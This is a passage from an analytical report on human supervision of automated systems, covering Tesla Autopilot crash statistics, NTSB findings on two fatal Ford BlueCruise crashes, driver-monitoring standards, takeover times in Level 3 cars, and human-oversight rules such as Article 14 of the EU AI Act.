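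The jurors held the driver mainly responsible for looking away but also made the company pay for a design that allowed it. Dividing fault this way avoids the moral crumple zone that Elish warned about. The outcome cannot be compared directly with the one in Tempe, because a civil jury can divide fault by percentage and needs less proof than a criminal court. The verdict also does not show what caused other Autopilot crashes, in which the driver may not have been pressing the accelerator.

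### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla's main defence is that supervised automation is safer than manual driving, even if some drivers misuse it. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 993,000 miles when Autopilot was not in use. It put the American average at one for every 702,000 miles. On these figures, Teslas using Autopilot went about six times as far between crashes as Teslas driven without it, and nine times as far as the American average.

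As with AI in breast screening, the benefits of Autopilot could outweigh the harm if it prevents more crashes than inattention causes. But Tesla's comparison of crash rates can't show this, because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile with or without it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much road type could matter. Suppose Autopilot has no effect on safety, and all cars crash 0.5 times per million miles on motorways and twice per million miles elsewhere. If 90 per cent of Autopilot miles are on motorways, its crash rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.65 per million miles. If only 30 per cent of manual miles are on motorways, the manual rate is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2, or 1.55. Manual driving would look 2.4 times as dangerous as Autopilot, even though both are equally safe on the same type of road. Tesla's reported gap is larger, so road type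 may not explain all of it.

Drivers also choose when to use Autopilot, and many take over in heavy rain or roadworks, so those harder miles are counted as manual driving. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the driver switched it off less than five seconds before, so last-moment takeovers don't distort the figures.

The comparison with the national average has other problems. Tesla counts crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint, while the national figure also includes many milder crashes reported to the police. Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and their owners differ in age and income from other drivers. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted an earlier set of Tesla's figures for road type and drivers' ages, and most or all of Autopilot's apparent advantage over other Teslas disappeared. He had to estimate both factors from outside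 data, so his result is stronger evidence that the raw comparison is unreliable than that Autopilot has no benefit.

After Williston, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make carmakers report their crashes and the miles customers drove with systems like Autopilot on. By 2020 the NTSB had classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable. Mileage alone would not settle the dispute, but Tesla could largely settle it by publishing crash rates with Autopilot on and off, for the same types of road and in similar weather.

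## Ford BlueCruise and the limits of cameras that watch the driver

Steering-wheel torque is a poor guide to where a driver is looking, so some carmakers now use a camera to follow the driver's eyes. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways as long as the camera detects that they are looking ahead. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. The NTSB's 2026 report on the crashes includes data from both cars' cameras, so we can compare what the drivers were doing with how the software classified it.

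### How BlueCruise checks a driver's attention

The camera sits on top of the steering column, facing the driver. Software uses the position of the driver's head and eyes to estimate whether she is looking at the windscreen, the central screen, the instrument panel or somewhere else. It counts her as attentive only if she is looking at the windscreen. If she looks elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the car usually shows a message and sounds a chime. (If she is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes three seconds after the message.) If she still doesn't look up, the alerts become more insistent, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

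The five-second timer restarts whenever the camera detects the driver looking at the road, even for 0.2 seconds. The system cannot detect whether a driver is drunk or drowsy. Ford's separate drowsiness detector relies on variations in steering, so it works only when the driver is steering by hand.

Drivers using BlueCruise most need to be attentive when something is standing still in the road. Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles, because Ford worried that it would brake for signs and bridges it mistook for stopped cars. Ford's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking could still act above that speed, but only if the car's radar and forward camera together detected a hazard with high confidence.

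### The last five seconds in San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving his Ford Mach-E home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

The road was straight, dry and lit, and according to the NTSB the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. At least some of its lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of the Ford saw the Honda in time to change lanes. Assuming the same reaction time and braking as for the Williston crash, a driver needs about 425 feet to stop from 74.7 mph, so the Ford's driver could have stopped if he had noticed the Honda four seconds before impact.

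He later told Ford that he was definitely paying attention to the road. The camera's data show where he was looking:

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 second |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 seconds |

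He spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen. (One passage in the NTSB's report gives his total time looking at the road as 0.4 seconds, but the separate glances add up to one second.) Each glance at the road restarted the timer, so the car gave no warning in those five seconds. The software rated him attentive with medium to high confidence.

His longest look at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds, within the two-second maximum recommended by NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices. But he spent too little time looking at the road in between. People can sometimes spot an obvious hazard in less than half a second, but they do much worse when hazards are rare, as stopped cars are on a quiet motorway at night. He also had to recognise that the Honda was not moving, mainly from how fast it seemed to grow. During his first look at the road, its apparent size would have increased by only about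 an eighth.

### Would a stricter rule have caught him?

The car had warned him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each alert meant that he had been looking away for five to eight seconds. The NTSB adds these two periods to the four seconds in the table and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That 30-second window should be slightly longer, because he must have started looking away 34 to 37 seconds before impact to trigger the first alert.

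Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a stricter rule. To earn its top ratings, a car must warn a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and only a look at the road of at least two seconds resets the count. By the NTSB's figures, the driver looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds, well over that limit, and none of his last three looks at the road lasted two seconds.

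We estimate that the count would have reached ten at the second alert, 8 seconds before impact, if both of the longer looks away lasted five seconds, and 14 seconds before impact if both lasted eight. The rule would then have continued to class him as distracted until the crash, whereas BlueCruise classed him as attentive after a glance.

This assumes that he never looked at the road for two seconds at a stretch between the recorded looks away. The record has a gap of at least 13 seconds after the first alert and another of three seconds after the second. If he looked at the road for that long during the first gap, the count would have restarted and might not have reached ten until the last three seconds, or at all.

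It is also uncertain whether another warning would have saved the Honda's driver. When the second alert came, the Honda was already in view and the Ford's driver still had about four seconds to notice it. Three seconds later, he was looking at the screen again. A two-second reset would at least let the car keep warning him until he had looked at the road long enough to understand what was ahead. Euro NCAP also requires the first warning after three seconds of looking away, so the second alert would have come earlier, between 10 and 13 seconds before impact.

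A shorter timer would have caught the glances in the last five seconds only if Ford had set the limit below 1.6 seconds, and then the car would also warn careful drivers who were checking their mirrors or reading a road sign. Adding up the time spent looking away would detect repeated short glances better, but it would still produce more alerts than Ford's rule, and the extra alerts could lead to alert fatigue.

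### The phone on the steering wheel in Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mach-E driven by a 23-year-old woman hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of the Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The crash killed the driver of the Prius, who was standing beside the cars, and the driver of the Elantra, who was getting out.

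According to the camera's data, the driver was looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact, and the software classified her as attentive with high confidence. But the one photograph the camera took, two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark object, apparently a phone, near the top of the steering wheel.

NTSB investigators tried to reproduce this in another Mach-E. They adjusted the seat and steering wheel to match her position, then asked a driver to look at markers on the windscreen and dashboard and at a phone held on top of the wheel. When he looked at the phone, whether it was upright or sideways, the software classed him as looking at the windscreen. When he looked at a marker just below the windscreen, it correctly classed him as looking away from the road. The camera faces the driver, so the phone above the wheel was outside its view. It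 measures the direction of the driver's gaze, and the phone was in the same direction as the road.

The test showed that she could have used her phone without triggering an alert, but not that she did. Phone records show that she was not calling or texting at the time, but they do not cover other apps, and the police could not download the phone's data. The NTSB thinks she was probably using the phone and that she held it there to avoid alerts. She had received one 26 seconds before the crash. If the NTSB is right, she was getting around the monitoring, as many Autopilot drivers do when they touch the wheel just enough to stop the warnings.

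A driver can also look straight at a hazard and not notice it. A camera that recognised phones would not detect that.

### Alcohol, speed and emergency braking

The woman in Philadelphia was also drunk. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired, and cannabis may have made her worse. A drunk driver might stare at the road and fail to react even without a phone. Her crash is therefore weaker evidence against the camera than the one in San Antonio, where police found no sign that the Ford's driver had been drinking. (The man in the stationary Honda had a blood alcohol level of about 0.3, which may be why he had stopped.)

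She was also driving at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The Elantra was visible from at least 524 feet, about five seconds away at her speed and nearly eight at the limit. With the same assumptions about reaction time and braking as before, she needed about 405 feet to stop, compared with about 195 at the limit. Another car had just swerved around the Elantra, and investigators could not tell how long it had blocked her view, so even a sober and attentive driver might not have been able to stop from 72 mph.

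Ford's design allowed the driver to go 27 mph over the speed limit. The company offers a version of cruise control that adjusts to the limit, but drivers can set it to go up to 20 mph over, and they can use BlueCruise without it. This feature was probably off, because she was driving faster than it allows.

Emergency braking was on in both cars, but it did not activate in either. In Philadelphia, the sensors did not detect the stopped Elantra until 0.4 seconds before impact, and then with the lowest level of confidence. Ford said it would not expect this generation of sensors to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to trigger braking at night and at such speeds. Safety organisations had not tested the model's braking under those conditions. At the time, their tests with a stopped car went up to 25 mph in the United States and 50 mph in Europe.

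From September 2029, American rules will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least to start braking at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary car at about 39 mph if it began to brake at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the lower speed would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Better braking would protect people from a driver's inattention even if the camera failed to detect it.

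The NTSB attributes both drivers' distraction partly to overreliance on BlueCruise. This is plausible because the studies of Autopilot found that drivers looked away for longer when the car was steering. But nobody knows how these two drove without automation. In ordinary cars, too, people look at navigation screens, and drunk drivers speed and use their phones. The stronger argument is that BlueCruise made such habits easier to get away with. Without automatic steering, a car whose driver spent four seconds out of five looking at a screen might well drift out of its lane, which would give him an immediate reason to look up.

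### Monitoring standards

Ford's settings were looser than Euro NCAP's requirements in several ways:

| | Ford's 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP's top ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First warning during one long look away | After 5 seconds | After 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
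| Phone held near the top of the wheel | Not detected | Car must detect it |

The NTSB took Euro NCAP's figures from a protocol dated October 2025, so Ford could not have designed the 2022 car to meet it. The comparison still shows that regulators can ask for more than Ford provided.

Euro NCAP's standard is voluntary, but European Union law requires cars to have a system that monitors the driver's gaze and warns of distraction. The requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026, whether the driver or the automation is steering. The United States has no such requirement.

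The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began rating Level 2 systems in 2024. It tests how accurately they track the driver's eyes and head, and whether they detect a driver holding a phone-shaped object. It also tests whether a weight attached to the steering wheel can fool the hands-on check. Both the IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems, so many other cars probably monitor their drivers no better.

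### Recommendations and responses

The NTSB recommended that Ford design its new cars to count repeated short looks away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and warn drivers sooner. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running and to tighten the speed settings. It asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, and the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for designing such systems. In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked all three for a response within 90 days.

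Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That finding does not answer the criticism, which was about the design, since the timer in San Antonio worked as Ford had intended.

NHTSA has also been investigating BlueCruise. *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* (Jacobs) reports that Ford told the regulator its safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents resulted from inattention or misuse. Ford said BlueCruise was safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention", a claim that does not cover the inattentive drivers the camera is meant to detect.

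Ford knew before it launched BlueCruise that people misunderstood such systems. In an early trial using General Motors' rival system, Super Cruise, 80 per cent of participants missed critical warnings when the system switched off, and a quarter thought the car could steer itself if it lost track of the lane markings. In Ford's own studies in 2019, more than half of participants pressed the wrong buttons or mistakenly believed the car would correct a drift out of its lane. Ford says it redesigned the displays and alerts before the launch to fix this. A camera cannot detect this mode confusion, because a driver may watch the road throughout and still expect the car to steer.

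NHTSA has moved slowly on driver-monitoring standards. In 2020 the NTSB asked it to develop them with SAE International, but SAE never responded to the NTSB. NHTSA said in July 2025 that it could write the standards alone, and presented some early research that November, but by March 2026 it had made no progress towards a rule. It has also missed Congress's November 2024 deadline for a rule requiring new cars to have technology that prevents drunk driving. Such technology might have prevented the Philadelphia crash regardless of how well the camera worked.

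### Does monitoring reduce crashes?

None of the research the NTSB cites compares crash rates with and without camera monitoring. The nearest evidence is an IIHS study of Level 2 systems in general. It compared Nissans and BMWs that had such a system with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. The cars with Level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates, and the IIHS concluded that the systems were mainly a convenience. They may prevent some crashes but cause others by making drivers less attentive, in which case better monitoring could help, or they may have little effect on safety.

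Ford could test its own monitoring by randomly assigning some cars a two-second reset and leaving others at 0.2 seconds, but crashes are too rare to give a quick answer. Jacobs reports that Ford counted nine crashes in hands-free mode and cited more than half a billion miles driven with BlueCruise, or about one crash per 55 million miles. At that rate, Ford would need about 2.6 billion miles in each group, enough to expect about 47 crashes in the unchanged group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halved crash rate at the usual level of statistical significance. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers took five years to cover their first billion hands-free miles, a total they reached in autumn 2026.

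Ford probably didn't hear about every crash, and a higher true crash rate would shorten the test. Ford could also get an answer much sooner by comparing how long drivers in the two groups look away, or how often they brake hard at the last moment. That would show whether stricter monitoring changes what drivers do, but not how many lives it saves.

### Why Level 2 crash counts are unreliable

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. They must report it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, was involved. According to the NTSB, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports by the end of 2025, about 85 per cent of the total. Ford had filed 35, and nine carmakers had filed fewer than ten each.

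A company can report only the crashes it knows about, which may partly explain why these figures make Teslas look far more dangerous than other cars. Tesla's cars send it crash data automatically, and 83 per cent of its reports give this as the source. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from a message the driver posted on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the NTSB contacted the company. Ford's cars sent it data about BlueCruise, but its data programmes were not designed to identify crashes and did not record whether the airbags had deployed. Only one of Ford's first 17 reports came from such data, and it was about a test vehicle.

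Other carmakers also sell many cars with Level 2 systems. Among 2023 models from nine large manufacturers, excluding Tesla, 54 per cent had one.

Automatic reporting doesn't explain the whole difference, though. The NTSB's percentages imply that about 415 of Tesla's reports came from other sources, such as complaints and the news, compared with about 330 for all other carmakers combined. Without automatic data, Tesla would probably have reported more than 415 crashes, because it would presumably have heard about some of the others from these sources too. The remaining gap could mean that Tesla's drivers use the system for more miles, that their crashes get more publicity, or that they crash more often per mile.

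Even when a carmaker hears about a crash, the data may be incomplete. The main BlueCruise computer recorded nothing about the San Antonio crash and only the last two seconds before the one in Philadelphia. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on. The NTSB wants new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes automatically and to record what the system was doing.

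Those changes would make the counts more complete, but comparing carmakers' crash rates would still require the mileage figures that the NTSB requested after the Williston crash. The NTSB closed that request in 2026 because NHTSA had not done enough, and did not ask for mileage in any of its new recommendations.

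## Ways to change the supervisor's job, and laws that require one

Steering-wheel sensors and driver cameras are meant to keep people watching an automated system, a task they do badly. Designers can instead change the task by letting supervisors stop watching until the system alerts them, planting targets for them to find, handing the work back to them now and then, or removing routine cases from their workload. Lawmakers increasingly require human supervisors, whether or not people are suited to the job.

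### Calling the driver back

A Level 3 car monitors the road itself and alerts the driver when she must take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs one such system, which keeps a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version of the regulation took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

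When the car meets a situation it can't handle, it prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving while it waits. The request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes fairly gently to a stop. It may not begin this stop until ten seconds after the first request, unless there has been a severe failure, in which case it may begin at once.

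When a handover is predictable, for example at a motorway exit, the car must request it early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres during a ten-second wait for a response. It then needs about 160 metres more to stop at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's limit for normal braking. The request must therefore come at least 520 metres before the exit, unless the car slows down while it waits. For surprises such as roadworks, which may be less than ten seconds away, the car must request a handover as soon as it detects them. It must still brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

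The driver may look away from the road but must stay available. The car checks that she is in her seat with her belt on, and that she has shown at least two signs of being awake, such as blinking or moving her head, in the last 30 seconds. Her availability is easier to check than her attention to the traffic, which Ford's camera sometimes misjudged.

Level 3 spares the driver the long passive watching that Bainbridge thought impossible, and the car has a fallback if she fails to respond. The fallback can also be dangerous, because a car that cannot change lanes by itself may end up stationary in a motorway lane, like the Honda in San Antonio.

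A more basic objection is that a car can call the driver only about problems it detects. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that automated systems often cannot judge the limits of their own abilities. The Tesla at Williston gave no sign of having detected the lorry, so it would not have called the driver. The UN regulation deals with this by requiring the system, while it is on, to avoid every collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The manufacturer has to demonstrate this before the car goes on sale. Level 3 therefore depends more on the quality of the machine than Level 2 does.

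### How long drivers take to respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from a request to take over, or from a hazard appearing, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending partly on the conditions:

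| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having more time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by a visual signal alone (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time, so these times depend on how urgent the situation seemed as well as how fast people can act. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Practice also made takeovers much faster, which suggests that an owner's first real takeover may be slower than these averages.

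Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly an owner reading her email would take over.

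Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency takeovers. Twenty-six people in a simulator either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car signalled them to drive. Reading made them slower and their times more variable. Claims Journal (2017) reported that takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Some people may have finished what they were reading first, since they had no reason to hurry. Still, the researchers advised designing for the whole range of drivers, not only the average (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017).

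An example with partly invented numbers shows why. Suppose that drivers take 2.7 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and that their times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in a hundred would then take 8 seconds or longer, and roughly one in 370 would take more than 10. An experiment with 26 people would probably include none of these very slow drivers, but a manufacturer whose cars hand over thousands of times a day would have several daily. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), by Martens and Zhang, makes the same point about the meta-analysis, whose figures are averages, whereas collisions come from the outliers.

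### Why a hand on the wheel comes too early

A driver can grab the wheel before she knows what is happening. According to Liang and colleagues, the time people take to position their hands and feet hardly changes between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore count a takeover from the first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent. This input shows that the driver has acted, but she may have steered towards a car she hasn't seen.

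Some researchers have therefore measured what drivers look at. *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, a study from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, tested 50 people who played a tablet game in a simulated Level 3 car. Half got a request to take over four seconds before they had to drive, and half got it six seconds before. The roads contained latent hazards, places where a danger might be about to emerge. Drivers with four seconds looked at 29 per cent of these, and those with six seconds looked at 47 per cent, still less than half.

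*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared drivers who were given control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard with people who had been driving throughout. Those taking over needed about 8 seconds to anticipate hazards as well as the continuous drivers. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite about 7 seconds for drivers who had been looking at something else.

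If people take the wheel after about 3 seconds but need 7 or 8 to understand the scene, the average driver spends 4 or 5 seconds driving in traffic she only partly understands. Ten seconds is long enough for most people to understand the scene and take over, but only if they use the time. A conscientious driver who takes the wheel at the first chime may be worse off than one who looks around first while the car keeps driving. The car can check whether her hands are on the wheel and her eyes are on the road, but not whether she understands what she sees.

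Carmakers could ask drivers to take over earlier, but Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, which would lead to alert fatigue in cars. They propose adjusting the time to the driver and the traffic, and giving the driver slightly more time than needed. Nobody yet knows how to calculate this extra time, and their account of how it relates to the quality of a takeover is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

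### Planting known targets

Some supervisors have to keep watching because the machine cannot detect when it needs help. Airport baggage screeners do this work, and real weapons are very rare. Threat Image Projection software inserts a realistic picture of a threat into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag at unpredictable moments. According to EDPS, it then immediately shows the screener whether she found or missed the threat.

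This makes targets more common and therefore easier to find. It also lets the screener learn when she hasn't looked enough, which people supervising reliable machines seldom find out.

The EDPS recommends planted targets for supervising automated decisions in general, but gives no figures for how many more real threats they help screeners find. The closest evidence it cites is an experiment in which exposing people to the machine's failures during training reduced automation bias. Similarly, in the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored the automation better when its reliability kept changing.

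A hospital could insert old mammograms with known cancers into a radiologist's reading list, some of them with an AI score that was too low. This would measure omission errors directly and faster than most audits. If the radiologist found 45 of 50 planted cancers, her true detection rate on such cases would probably be between 79 and 96 per cent. By contrast, an audit based on an endoscopist's adenoma detection rate would need hundreds of colonoscopies.

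The method works only if planted targets look like real ones. Otherwise, screeners might learn to spot the planted targets without getting better at finding actual weapons. Planted errors also take time and could make doctors doubt good advice, and a hospital would need a reliable way to remove the false cases before anyone called a patient back. The idea mostly fails on the road, because a driver who brakes for an imaginary pedestrian may cause a crash. The EDPS's milder alternative is an "awareness checkpoint", such as a quick question about the current situation. Drivers could answer one in light traffic, though doing so would take some of their attention.

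### Handing the task back at intervals

Adaptive automation moves a task between the person and the machine during the work, either on a schedule or when the person seems to need it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested it in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), using a flight simulation much like the one from 1993, in which an automated routine monitored the engines. Midway through, some participants monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they detected significantly more of the automation's failures than people whose automation had run without a break. Giving everyone the manual period worked about as well as giving it only to those who had been monitoring badly.

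This is the best evidence for Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control for part of each shift. However, it shows a benefit within a single experiment, and manual periods may work less well once they become routine. Regular work without AI does not seem to have protected the Polish endoscopists. Perhaps manual work restores people's attention to the machine but does not maintain the effort they make when working without it. The two studies measured different things, so both results could hold.

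The main objection is that each transfer creates the same problem as a handover in a Level 3 car. A pilot who gets a task back needs time to understand its current state, and she may be unsure who is doing what, which can lead to mode confusion. A system that returns work when she appears inattentive could also do so while she is busy with something more important. Airlines can limit these risks by scheduling transfers for quiet periods and telling the crew in advance. Carmakers have less control over conditions, and the driver may have bought the system to avoid the work.

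### Leaving routine cases to the machine

Some companies that removed the operator from their robotaxis kept staff who can help remotely. The car drives itself and sends a query to a control room when it needs help, for example to decide whether it may pass a blocked lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras and answers the query or suggests a route. The assistant handles specific problems instead of watching hours of uneventful driving, and can serve many cars.

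A robotaxi can usually stop while it waits for help, so remote assistance comes close to meeting Bainbridge's condition that stopping should be simple and inexpensive. But the remote assistant, like the Level 3 driver, starts without knowing what is happening around the car, and the car has to detect when it needs help. Connection delays also mean that she can't be relied on to respond to a danger two seconds away, so the car must handle emergencies alone.

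Requests for help can also arrive together. Suppose 500 cars each need a minute's help every two hours. On average, about four assistants will be busy. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and every car needs a minute's help every ten minutes, the company suddenly needs 50. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's robotaxis sent requests to staff to confirm what to do at junctions where the lights were out. The company said afterwards that a backlog of requests had delayed some replies and added to congestion.

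In radiology, the corresponding proposal is to let AI clear the scans it classifies as normal without a radiologist. MASAI did not do this. If a screening programme let MASAI's software clear every mammogram below the top score, it would miss about 13 per cent of the cancers that screening now detects. The programme would therefore have to set the cut-off much lower, which would save less work.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software could clear half of all mammograms and that this half contained only 2 per cent of the cancers. If there were 6.4 detectable cancers per 1,000 women, the mammograms left for radiologists would contain 12.5 per 1,000. Cancers would be nearly twice as common in the mammograms they read, which should make them easier to catch. A trial could measure whether radiologists found enough extra cancers to make up for those the software cleared.

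Radiologists could check a random sample of the cleared scans, but the sample would have to be very large. In this example, about one in every 3,900 cleared scans would contain a missed cancer, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. EDPS also points out that sampling finds errors only after the decision has taken effect, and doesn't help people whose cases are not in the sample. It suggests sampling more heavily where the system has low confidence. That would find more of the uncertain cases, but not the cancers in scans that the software was confident were clear.

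### What the laws require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, and it requires providers to supply the system in a form that enables users to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The oversight measures should match the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

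Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article also does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU approval rules.

These duties have not started yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

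The requirement to be able to intervene has a stronger basis than the requirement to be aware of bias. A person can't stop a machine without a means of stopping it, but awareness gave Skitka's students and the doctors trained in AI only partial protection against automation bias at best. Jovchevski and colleagues propose building some friction into the software, with tools that prompt users to reflect on a recommendation or give them reasons to doubt it. A provider could use such tools to comply with Article 14, but would need to test whether they improve decisions or only add a step.

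In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device, so its maker does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The FDA explains how it interprets the conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026.

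The exemption makes sense for a program that displays a published guideline next to the patient's results, because a doctor can check the match in a moment. It is harder to justify when checking the program's advice takes as long as working out the answer without it. A doctor who can review the reasoning may still not do so, and the experiments on explanations suggest that being given reasons may make her trust wrong advice more.

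### Can a required human make things worse?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argued that people cannot do what such policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) similarly warns that an organisation may test a system less thoroughly because it expects a person to catch the errors, and that relying on that person alone can legitimise a defective system. That person may also take the blame when the system fails, a role Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

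People with the authority to overrule a machine do not always use it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator experiment in which an automated checklist prompted pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, although the instruments contradicted the checklist, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Formal authority can also be difficult to use in practice. In Poland, job-centre advisers were formally allowed to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories of support, but according to the EDPS they had too much work and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

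How much harm the false reassurance does depends on how many errors the person catches. Suppose that a regulator would accept a system working alone if it made errors in 2 per cent of cases, but accepts one with errors in 10 per cent because somebody checks it. If she catches 60 per cent of the errors, 4 per cent of cases still end in one, twice as many as under the stricter rule. In general, if the regulator would tolerate an error rate of a without a person and b with one, she must catch a share of at least

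1 − a/b

of the errors for the public to be no worse off. Here that is 80 per cent, before counting any correct decisions that she wrongly reverses.

The reply is that a law can require a human without lowering the standard for the machine. The AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, so a provider cannot lawfully use human oversight as a substitute for either. If the system's error rate stays at 2 per cent, even a person who catches only a quarter of the errors helps, provided she doesn't reverse too many correct decisions. In the study of computer-read electrocardiograms, clinicians rejected most of the wrong diagnoses. Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, but that well-adjusted human and technical safeguards together offer the best chance of reducing the risk.

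This reply is convincing only if regulators enforce the standard for the machine and find out what the person contributes. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. The EDPS wants standard measures of how well oversight works, and outside audits of the people as well as the software. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's assessments in 95 per cent of cases. They could have done so because of automation bias or because the system is usually right. To tell which, the auditors would need to know how often officers changed incorrect assessments.
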